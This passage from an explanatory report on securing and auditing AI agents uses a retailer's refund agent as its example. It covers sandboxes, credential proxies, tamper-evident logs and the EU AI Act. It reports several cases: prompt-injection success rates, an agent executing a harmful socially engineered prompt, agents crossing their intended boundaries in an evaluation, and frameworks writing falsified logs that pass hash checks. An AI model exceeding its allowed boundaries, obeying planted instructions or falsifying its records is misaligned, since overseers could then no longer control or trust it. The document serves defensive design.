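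Claude Cowork had a similar problem. Its loop first ran inside the virtual machine, so users couldn't use the product if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside, so the agent can now respond and help with the error, while its code still runs inside. The company considers the effect on security minimal. The earlier design did have the advantage that no component outside the machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user might approve running a command without the sandbox.

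Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor, so a company may have to give up some detection to get better prevention. The security software that companies install on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards instead. Similarly, Google Cloud says its threat detection service for agents isn't available when an agent uses Agent Gateway.

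### Limits on files

A sandbox needs some files to be useful. Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. For the monthly report, the retailer could share a read-only copy of the refund data and an empty folder for the result. A faulty program could then produce a wrong report but couldn't alter the refund data.

The person who shares the folders sets these limits, although a company administrator can restrict which folders employees may share. But the agent stops whenever it needs a file nobody thought to include. People may then share a much larger folder to avoid the interruptions, which removes most of the protection.

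File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that code could send out any secret it can read if there were no network limits, and that without file limits it could change the system around it and regain network access.

### Outbound network rules

The retailer's most useful network rule is to let the sandbox connect only to the gateway. If a program in the sandbox tries to contact the payment system directly, the connection fails, whether the attempt came from a planted instruction or a mistake by the model.

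Many companies instead permit a list of hosts, such as the address of a supplier's API. This is easier to set up but weaker than it looks. Anthropic initially thought of such a list as a filter on destinations, but after a security report it concluded that each entry is better understood as permission for everything a program can do at that address. For instance, a website that lets a program download software may also accept uploads. The retailer should therefore check what each listed host would let a program send as well as fetch.

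Host names reveal little about the content of encrypted traffic, which limits network rules that rely only on them. Google's gateway decrypts outgoing requests to inspect them, so the agent's machine must trust the gateway's certificate. Google installs the certificate automatically for agents it builds from source code, but customers who bring their own container must add it themselves.

Strict rules also take work to maintain. Google's gateway matches host names exactly and blocks unlisted ones, including those of Google's own logging and monitoring services. If the retailer's developers forget to list an address the agent needs at start-up, the agent may fail to deploy. A Google tutorial therefore begins in dry-run mode and switches to enforcement later. It also gives every agent in a project access to every registered destination. That's convenient for a demonstration, but it would let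 the retailer's report-writing agent reach the payment system if that system were registered.

Network rules on the sandbox don't always cover tools that run elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic documented that the sandbox's network settings had no effect on the web search and web page tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the list of permitted hosts also applied to those tools, but only for sandboxes that Anthropic hosts. A company that hosts its own sandbox still has to restrict the web tools separately.

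### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If the password to the order database is inside the sandbox, any program there can probably read it. A proxy, which is a service that forwards network requests, can add the password later. OpenAI documents how this works:

1. The retailer stores the real key in a vault outside the sandbox and lists the hosts that may receive it.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a meaningless piece of text under the name the program expects.
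3. The program sends a request with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. The proxy checks the destination. If the host is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

If the program tries to print the key or send it to an outsider, it exposes only the placeholder. Anthropic offers the same arrangement, and Docker has a version for companies that build their own sandboxes.

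However, the program can still use the key without having it. If the retailer attached its payment key in this way, a program could issue a refund of 6,000 dollars. For the monthly report, the retailer should attach only a key that can read orders. When a program needs to make changes, the proxy can check the request first. In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, for example, the proxy checks, among other things, that the agent is saving code changes to the permitted branch of the project before it adds the real credential.

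Using narrow keys without the vault would be simpler, but Anthropic argues that this relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with limited access, which gets weaker as models improve. The retailer can reasonably use both, because a narrow key limits misuse at the approved host and the vault prevents theft.

OpenAI's proxy can only insert a key into an encrypted web request, so it doesn't help a program that needs the key to sign a document locally. It also doesn't supply keys to sandboxes that customers run themselves.

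When a customer changes a key, a running session on Anthropic's service uses the new key at its next request, according to Anthropic, but OpenAI's customers have to start a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key with the company that issued it, so if the retailer suspects misuse, it should cancel the key with the issuer first.

### What the platforms supply in late 2026

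Ansari compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS using documentation from May 2026 and found that only OpenAI had a first-party sandbox, meaning one supplied by the vendor itself. The comparison is now out of date.

The count was also narrow at the time. OpenAI had announced its product in April, in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), as a feature of its framework. The machines came from the developer or from companies such as Cloudflare and Modal, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK with new sandbox support for safer AI agents* explains. Anthropic was already running hosted sandboxes in its managed service. Since September, OpenAI has also run the machines, on the same infrastructure as its products Codex and ChatGPT.

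| | Anthropic, Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI, Agents API | Google, Agent Runtime with Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | New Linux container for each session | Separate Linux workspace for each session | Google's runtime, optionally in the customer's own container |
| Outbound access without further settings | In May 2026, open except for a safety blocklist | Open | Blocked, once the gateway enforces its policies |
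| How the customer limits it | List of hosts; patterns allowed | No access, or a list of 1 to 100 exact hosts | Register each exact host and grant the agent access |
| Where keys for outside services can be kept | Vault; a proxy adds them | Vault; a proxy adds them | Vault; the gateway handles users' credentials in some set-ups |
| Important tasks left to the customer | Choose limited networking; record changes to the settings | Choose restricted networking; cancel old keys with their issuers | Attach the gateway; turn off dry-run mode |

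The open defaults matter most. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic's network limits held up in its tests but protect only customers who switch them on. Anthropic's November documentation recommends limited mode unless the agent must reach sites that nobody can list in advance. Commands in the sandbox also run without approval by default. A retailer that accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's May defaults would have isolated its own computers from the agent, but the agent's code could still have sent the refund data almost anywhere.

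AWS and Microsoft also supply isolated machines. The runtime in AWS's AgentCore gives each session its own micro virtual machine. Ansari found that AWS left the sandbox to customers, but that finding concerned the older Bedrock Agents service. Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Ansari's comparison didn't cover, offers "dynamic sessions" that isolate model-written code with Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. With either company, customers still decide which data and permissions the code gets.

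#### Who can change the settings

A sandbox helps less if any developer can quietly loosen it. Of the documented safeguards against this, Google's is the strongest. A central team can set an organisation policy that stops anyone from creating or updating an agent on Agent Runtime unless the agent uses an approved gateway. The policy can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Agents created before 29 April 2026 can't use the gateway, so the retailer would have to find and replace them.

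OpenAI lets a company save its network settings in a template, and a session that uses the template can't widen the access those settings allow. Anthropic's environments, which hold the equivalent settings, have no version history. If someone permits another host in March and removes it in April, the company can't tell from the environment which rules applied to a session in between. Anthropic advises customers who often change these settings to keep their own record.

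#### Sandboxes that customers run themselves

Customers who run their own sandboxes have more control but also take on extra work. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, they should run the code in isolated machines such as virtual machines, keep users apart when their data must not mix, allow connections only to approved destinations, and keep outside credentials with a broker, which does the same job as the proxy. One OpenAI key has to remain readable in the sandbox, so OpenAI limits that key to connecting the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

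A third company can take over much of this work. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the agent loop and Cloudflare supplies the sandbox and the outbound controls. The retailer would then depend on both companies and should settle in advance which of them investigates when something goes wrong.

### How well isolation works

After Anthropic added the process sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. This should help with approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

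The security case for isolation rests largely on how the alternatives fail. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2026, attackers who planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Filters are even less effective when the harmful request comes from the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and the agent carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it, because the request appeared to be what the user wanted.

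Those limits can fail too. In Anthropic's experience, established software such as hypervisors and gVisor has been dependable, but a proxy the company wrote itself failed. This suggests that a retailer should use well-tested isolation software where it can and spend most of its testing on the parts it has built or configured itself. Customers often have little besides a product's track record to judge it by. Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that sandbox products rarely come with enough documentation to show how far to trust them.

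METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents crossed their intended boundaries during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A company should therefore test its isolation rather than assume that it works.

The retailer can do some of this cheaply with a test program that runs inside the sandbox. The program tries to open a dummy file that it shouldn't be able to read, contact a harmless address that isn't on the list, and print a test key. The first two attempts should fail, and the third should produce only the placeholder. The retailer should repeat the test whenever someone changes the network settings, the container or the agent's tools. This test catches configuration mistakes but not unknown flaws in the isolation software, so if the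 agent has access to valuable data, the retailer should also pay outside specialists to look for such flaws.

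## Logs and what they can prove

Some mistakes and attacks will get past every control, and then someone has to work out what the agent did. An accountant may find that the retailer paid one refund too many, or an auditor may ask whether a manager really approved every refund above 100 dollars. Whether they can establish what happened depends mostly on which records exist and who wrote them.

### Four records of one refund

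If the retailer runs a framework on its own server and sends tool calls through a gateway, the kettle refund appears in four records:

| Record | What it contains | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | The complaint, the proposed refund of 60 dollars, and the result that the retailer's software reported | The provider, in its copy; the retailer, in its own copy and in the results it reports |
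| Framework's trace | Each step in order, with times | The retailer's developers; an agent that can run code on the same machine |
| Gateway's decisions | The caller, the call and the verdict | Whoever administers the gateway: the retailer's security team or a cloud company |
| Payment system's record | 60 dollars paid on order 12345, with a reference number | The payment company |

Even the gateway's log shows at most that the gateway forwarded the call and received a reply, not that the money moved.

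How independent these records are depends on who is checking them. The retailer's own auditors can use the gateway's log to check the developers, provided a different team runs the gateway. For a customer or a regulator, the trace and the gateway's log may both be the retailer's own account of what happened.

The records are most useful when they disagree. Suppose the accountant's extra refund turns out to be on the kettle:

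| Record | Refunds on order 12345 |
|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | One proposed |
| Framework's trace | One, successful |
| Gateway's decisions | Two requests, both allowed |
| Payment system's record | Two payments of 60 dollars |

The model proposed only one refund, so the second request came from the retailer's software. Probably a confirmation got lost, the framework tried again, and its trace kept only the successful attempt. If the gateway had logged one request instead of two, the retailer would have to check whether a request had bypassed the gateway or the payment company had made a mistake. The retailer couldn't explain the missing 60 dollars from the trace alone.

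### What a decision record needs

An auditor can compare logs only if they contain enough detail. For a 400-dollar refund that needs a manager's approval, a useful record would look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | refund-agent 3.2, with a hash of its instructions | Was this the version the retailer had approved? |
| User | Account 5521, taken from the login | Whose orders could the agent refund? |
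| Proposed action | issue_refund, order 20417, 40,000 cents | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Relevant history | Price of 400 dollars from the look-up; no earlier refunds this month | Which facts did the rules use? |
| Policy version | Refund rules, version 7 | Which rules applied that day? |
| Verdict | Ask a person, because the amount exceeds 100 dollars | Why did the refund wait? |
| Approver | The manager's account, tied to this order and amount | Who accepted responsibility? |
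| Outcome | Paid, with the payment company's reference | Did the action take effect? |
| Time and request identifier | Times of proposal, approval and payment | Which entries in other logs belong to it? |

A draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for agent identity has a similar list of minimum fields, including the agent, the user, the tool, the action and the decision. However, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the draft doesn't require the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and still omit the amount of every refund.

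The outcome needs a second log entry because the software makes its decision before the payment. Munoz (2026) proposes two linked records in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*. The first contains a hash of the request that the policy engine authorised, and the second contains a hash of the request that the software then sent. If a bug changes 400 dollars to 4,000 in between, the hashes differ. The existing software for this proposal doesn't yet record which user the agent is acting for, so a retailer would have to add that.

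### OpenTelemetry and trace identifiers

Products often store the same fact under different names, which makes their logs hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for AI systems. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one step with a start and an end time. All the spans from one task form a trace, and a shared identifier links them across services:

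1. A complaint arrives, and the retailer's application creates a random trace identifier.
2. The framework records a span for the agent's run and one for each model call and tool call. Each span also names the span that started it.
3. When the framework calls the gateway, it sends the trace identifier with the request.
4. The gateway records its own span under the same identifier, so one search finds both.

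The conventions for MCP use a web standard, W3C Trace Context, for step 3. The chain ends at the first service that ignores the identifier, and the payment company may well ignore it, so the retailer should also store the payment's reference number. The identifier is a good way to find related entries but weak evidence that they belong together, because the calling software chooses it and could attach the wrong one.

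By default, a trace contains too little for an audit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and the call's identifier but makes the arguments and the result optional, since they may be sensitive. A default trace would show that the refund tool ran but not how much it refunded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's version and the conversation. The documented fields for a tool call don't include the policy version, verdict or approver, so the retailer has to add them.

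Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but a retailer that kept one trace in ten would have no trace for most disputed refunds.

The conventions are unfinished. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, and its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only links there. The new repository marks them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August, according to Boyu Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry. OpenTelemetry tells existing products not to switch to newer names by default, so two products may use different names for the same field. A retailer can use the conventions now, but a search for only the new name could silently miss refunds logged under the old one.

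### Making changes to a log visible

An employee who caused a wrong refund might want to edit the log afterwards. Four measures make this harder, and each deals with a weakness in the one before it.

**Append-only storage** lets the framework add entries but not change or delete them. Whoever administers the storage may still be able to do both.

**A hash chain** makes such edits visible. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry contains a number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

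`hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n)`

A log can chain its entries with SHA-256, a standard hash function, so that each entry's hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 57 from 400 dollars to 40, its contents no longer match its hash. If they recalculate that hash, entry 58 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But an administrator with full access can recalculate every later entry, and the new chain will then pass the check.

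**A digital signature** stops anyone without the writer's secret key from producing a valid replacement chain, but the writer can still replace the chain and sign the new one.

**An outside receipt** closes that gap. The retailer regularly sends the latest hash to a third party, which stores it and returns a signed, dated receipt. If the retailer later rewrites an entry that the receipt covers, the log's hashes no longer match the receipt. The retailer can still change entries made since the last receipt without being detected, so a daily receipt leaves up to a day's refunds unprotected.

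*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a public blockchain as the third party. A storage service whose entries nobody can change for a fixed period would also work, as long as the retailer doesn't control it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. For the same reason, an IETF draft calls for independent parties to hold the evidence.

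#### Signed receipts for decisions

A receipt can also cover a single decision. In June, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed AgentBound, a service that checks an agent's actions and issues what they call governance receipts:

1. The service checks the action against the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the target website's description of what the action does. The strictest verdict wins.
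2. The service writes a receipt with the action, the versions of the permissions and rules, each separate verdict and the final decision.
3. The agent signs the receipt with its own key.
4. The service signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature.

In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the final decision is to ask a person. If someone later changes "review" to "permit" in the receipt, the service's signature no longer matches, which an outsider can check with the public keys.

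So far AgentBound is a design without published test results. It assumes that nobody steals the keys and that every action passes through the service. The service issues the receipt when it decides whether to permit an action, so a receipt for a 400-dollar refund would show that the service permitted the payment but not that the payment company made it.

Anthropic and Google attach signatures that let each company recognise its own models' output, but according to Ansari, outsiders can't use them to verify it. In May 2026, neither OpenAI nor AWS signed individual tool calls. An auditor who wants proof of what a model proposed therefore has to ask the model provider.

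### A signed log can still be incomplete or false

A signature shows that nobody without the key has altered the record since the writer signed it. The signature is still valid if the writer left out a refund or recorded one that never happened.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain by adding it to the framework of aider, a coding agent, and making the framework write false records. In 14 runs the framework left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

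Records can also be incomplete when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, the framework rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the records were not missing any effects, but an investigator looking for attempts at forbidden actions could have missed them. Across five frameworks, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

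Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked models and people to find the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A majority of the human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so clumsy forgeries would probably be easier to catch.

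Keeping a second record outside the framework worked much better. The researchers logged everything that passed between the framework and the model in a separate ledger, then checked the framework's own record against it for missing entries and for false entries that the ledger didn't contain. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

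Few companies get such a record from their framework. In all 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the framework itself wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log. For refunds, however, the retailer's payment company already keeps its own record.

#### Proving that something never happened

Suppose the retailer claims that a manager approved every refund above 100 dollars in March. One such refund with no recorded approval disproves the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. The claim is harder to confirm, because the agent's software could make an unapproved refund without recording it. Its log would then look exactly as if the refund had never happened, and no check of that log could distinguish the two cases, however good the signatures are. Zhao uses this argument to prove formally that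 an auditor can't confirm such a claim from the agent's own records alone.

Zhao illustrates the difficulty with an invented company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The auditor finds three problems:

- **A confirmation without an approval.** The agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, and the mail gateway delivered it. But the separate server that issues approvals has none for this email. The company's claim is false if that server's log is complete.
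- **A lost log.** For another email, the approval server's log disappeared when the company moved its storage. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email.
- **An extra email.** The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account.

The extra email shows that even a complete gateway log can fail as proof when an account is shared. Zhao recommends that companies settle in advance which policy version and period a claim covers, which records would prove or disprove it, and who writes those records. The retailer could then learn before March, rather than during a dispute, that its developers write both the refund log and the approval log.

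### Running a decision again

If a customer disputes a refusal months later, the retailer can rerun a written rule on the recorded facts and should get the same verdict. The retailer needs the rule as it stood at the time, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend storing the active policy version at every step. AgentBound also stores a hash of the owner's rules, so an auditor can confirm that the retailer has produced the right text.

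The record has to include all the data used to apply the rule. If a rule limits refunds to 460 dollars a month, the retailer must store the customer's total at the time of the decision, because today's total could give a different result. If a rule depends on events in the hour before a decision, the retailer must store those events and their times.

A different verdict means something is missing or wrong, such as an altered entry or the wrong version of the policy engine. A matching verdict shows only that the engine applied the rule correctly to the recorded facts, which may be false.

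A model's output, like a judge model's verdict, may differ on a rerun. Some providers accept a seed, a number that influences the model's random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry's description of that field, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". The provider may also have withdrawn the model. The retailer therefore needs the stored output to establish what the model proposed in March.

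Stored outputs can still help test a new control. The retailer can feed the recorded responses through the framework, with the payment system disconnected, and see whether a new hook would have stopped a bad refund. This test is valid only up to the first blocked call, because the real model might have tried something else after that.

### Private data in the log

A complete log of the retailer's agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Someone who steals the log no longer needs to break into the customer database. Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing it into two tiers:

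| | Decision records | Content of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Agent, rule version, verdict, amount, time | The complaint, the customer's record, the email |
| Who may read it | Auditors and the security team, routinely | A few investigators, after an incident |
| How long the retailer keeps it | Longer | Only as long as it may need the content |

OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement for production systems with sensitive data. The application stores the content separately, under its own access rules, and puts only a reference in the trace. The retailer should still check what ends up in the first tier, because a free-text reason from a judge model, for example, could repeat the customer's whole complaint.

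Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the entry and erases only its encrypted content when the retention period ends. The software records the deletion as a new entry. The chain still passes the check because the software calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a digest (a hash of the content), not from the encrypted content. An auditor can still confirm that the agent requested a refund and the engine allowed it.

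A hash doesn't always hide the content it was made from, though. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the content.

Encryption also lets the retailer disclose less in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and allows the operator to reveal events one at a time. The retailer could show a court the record of one refund without revealing other customers' records.

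#### Zero data retention removes an outside copy

A zero-data-retention contract leaves fewer places from which customer data can leak, but it also removes evidence. In one of the tests by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copy matched their outside ledger byte for byte, so a provider's copy can be a good check on a framework's record. Without the provider's copy, the retailer's may be the only record of what the model proposed. Under the usual 30-day retention, the provider's copy will already have been deleted if a complaint arrives after two months.

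The contract also binds only the provider. The retailer's trace store, its gateway and any monitoring company it uses may each keep the same complaint for years. A retailer that promises customers nobody stores their messages has to check all of these places.

According to Ansari, Google can write requests and responses for some other companies' models on its cloud to a database table that the customer owns, if the customer uses a regional service address. The retailer then decides how long to keep the content, but it may also be able to edit the table. The retailer could send a hash of each new entry to a third party straight away, so that later edits could be detected. The hash would reveal nothing about the complaint if it included a secret random value.

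## Which governance requirements the architecture can enforce

Software can prevent violations of a governance requirement if three conditions hold:

1. Software at some control point has the data it needs to decide whether the action breaks the requirement.
2. It has those data before the action takes effect.
3. Every route to the effect passes through that control point.

The 100-dollar limit meets all three, because the amount is in the request and every refund has to go through the payment system. If the data arrive only after an action has taken effect, the retailer can detect violations but not prevent them.

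The retailer also has to be able to intervene at the control point. Kaptein and colleagues note that some outside agent services provide logs but no way to intercept an action, so a company that relies on the service alone can only detect violations. They also point out that some checks need to run only once. For example, software can check whether an agent has a registered owner before the task starts, because the answer doesn't depend on what the agent does.

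The table applies the test to ten requirements. The information barrier among them is the bank's rule that its advisers must not share deal data with its traders.

| Requirement | Control point | Prevent or detect? | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above 100 dollars | Gateway or payment system | Prevent | That the customer is owed the money |
| A manager approves larger refunds | Refund tool, which looks up the approval | Prevent | That the manager read the request |
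| Customer data stay in the EU | Outbound network rules; choice of region for the model and tools | Prevent | Where recipients send the data next |
| Advisers' data never reach traders | Policy engine with a record shared by all agents | Prevent, if the data carry labels | That the labels are right |
| Staff and agents use addresses only for deliveries | Customer database | Prevent access; at best detect misuse | What the model used the address for |
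| Every refund leaves a record | Gateway that refuses any call it cannot log | Prevent | That the record is true |
| A person can stop the agent | Identity service, gateway and payment system | Prevent further actions | That someone notices the problem in time |
| Customers know they are talking to an AI | Chat application, which shows a notice first | Prevent | That customers read the notice |
| No discrimination | None for a single decision; analysis of many | Mostly detect | Whether a difference has a fair reason |
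| Accurate decisions | Look-ups for single facts; reviews of samples | Prevent some errors, detect others | That the agent's judgement was right |

All ten are prohibitions. A duty to act, such as answering every complaint within two weeks, also needs someone to step in when the deadline passes.

### When software enforces only part of a requirement

A check on data location can easily miss a route. The retailer's gateway can block calls to tools on servers outside the EU. But every request to the model contains the customer's record, and those requests usually don't pass through the tool gateway. If the model runs in the United States, the record leaves the EU on the first turn. The retailer therefore has to choose a European region for the model as well, and check where the provider's own tools run.

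According to Kaptein and colleagues, Kyvvu's engine may miss violations of the information barrier when many agents work at once, because there is a slight delay before it updates the record that all agents share. The bank could make each agent wait until the record is up to date, but this would slow the agents somewhat.

Purpose limits are harder to enforce. The database can withhold an address unless a delivery is open, but once the address is in the model's context, no software can reliably detect whether it influenced the agent's decision on a refund.

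Companies often deal with such requirements by enforcing a simpler rule in their place. This is reasonable, but the simpler rule may allow a lot that the original requirement forbids. Three of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues have this weakness:

- The purpose policy blocks an agent if nobody has registered a purpose for it. It doesn't check whether the agent keeps to that purpose.
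- The personal-data policy requires a step that checks for personal data before the agent acts on any. A planted instruction could still get the agent to disclose the data after that step.
- The approval policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless an approval appears somewhere earlier in the execution path. As written, a manager who approves one harmless email has also unlocked every later external action in the same task, including a 400-dollar refund.

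The third is easy to fix by tying each approval to one action. Fixing the other two would require judging meaning or intent, so a simpler approach was chosen instead.

### Requirements about many decisions

Discrimination usually can't be found in a single refund decision. Suppose the agent grants refunds for 90% of 1,000 complaints from one group of customers and 80% of 1,000 similar complaints from another. The difference is far too large to be chance, but each refusal may look reasonable on its own. With only 20 complaints from each group, the same rates would give 18 refunds and 16, a difference that could easily be chance. So the retailer may treat many customers unfairly before it can detect the pattern.

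It also has to know who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of data about, for example, ethnicity or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Hiding customers' names from the model would prevent some discrimination, but not all, because a postcode or writing style may reveal much the same information.

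The architecture can enforce accuracy only partly. The refund tool can compare the amount with the order database and stop a wrong payment. But nobody at the retailer knows for certain whether the kettle was broken, so software can't check that before paying. For other tasks there may be no correct answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities.

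An agent can also get worse so gradually that each action still passes its checks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's violation scores over time, but nobody has settled how much change should worry a company.

### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, though it calls the Commission's thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

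Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the industry foundation that hosts MCP, stresses that whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does and where it is used, not on how powerful its model is. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act doesn't list issuing refunds as a high-risk use. If the retailer built a second agent to rank job applicants, that agent probably would be high-risk.

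Some legal duties still apply to the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) also points to data-protection and cybersecurity laws that apply alongside the Act.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers can't know every use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses were feasible.

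The start dates for the high-risk duties have changed too, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older papers, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026. The retailer's hiring agent therefore doesn't yet have to meet the requirements below.

It might not have to meet them in 2027 either. Under the amended Act, most high-risk systems already in use on the starting date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could happen quickly for an agent, since developers often replace the model or add tools. The retailer could use the hashes in an agent registry to detect each change, but a lawyer would have to judge whether it was significant. AAIF advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever its purpose, data, tools or affected users change.

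The July amendment mentions agents by name only in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, where "agentic AI" appears under other emerging technologies. The code helps show which assessors may examine an agent but adds no requirement for the agent itself.

### What the Act requires of the software

The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A retailer that built its own hiring agent would be both.

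| Article | Duty | What the architecture can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages risks over the system's whole life | Counts of violations and blocked actions | Which risks to people are acceptable |
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Framework and gateway logs | Whether the logs are complete |
| 14 | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Approval steps and stop functions | Whether the overseers pay attention |
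| 15 | The system is appropriately accurate, robust and secure | Checks on tool calls; isolation | What counts as appropriate |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | Storage with a retention period | Copies that other companies hold |
| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps logs | Matching settings; alerts; storage | The overseers' competence |

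Logging is the requirement best suited to enforcement by the architecture. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow" automatic recording over its lifetime. Kaptein and colleagues say this applies as far as technically feasible, but the article contains no such exception.

The article is vague about what logs must contain. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logging events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A hiring agent's log could arguably comply without the arguments of its tool calls, but the retailer should record them anyway, because an investigator would struggle to find out why the agent rejected someone without them.

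Articles 19 and 26 require logs under the company's control to be kept for at least six months. Model providers usually keep them for 30 days, so the retailer has to store its own copy.

Some duties in Article 26 concern people, not software. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A platform could prevent the agent from starting until someone ticks a box confirming this, but, as with the registered purpose, it would record only that someone had ticked the box.

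### How well runtime controls match the Act

Kaptein and colleagues argue that their policy engine fits the Act's requirements naturally, connecting its audit log to Article 12 and its registration checks to the transparency and documentation rules in Articles 13 and 16. The log fits Article 12 well, but the registration checks ensure only that documents exist, not that they are accurate.

For Article 9, they propose a risk budget. The organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations within a limit:

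`expected number of tasks that end in a violation ≤ B`

If `B` is 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment across all its agents. This gives managers a figure to discuss. It also shows that an engine blocking everything has no violations but gets no work done.

However, the budget can be only one part of risk management under Article 9. It depends on the uncalibrated violation scores, and it counts violations of the company's own policies, whereas Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the basic version, a refund one dollar over the limit uses up as much of the budget as the leak of an applicant's medical record. According to the paper, weighting violations by severity would be easy, but someone would still have to decide how much a leaked record should count.

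#### Does pausing for approval satisfy Article 14?

Kaptein and colleagues call a pause for human approval a "direct implementation" of Article 14. The text supports a weaker claim. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
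- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

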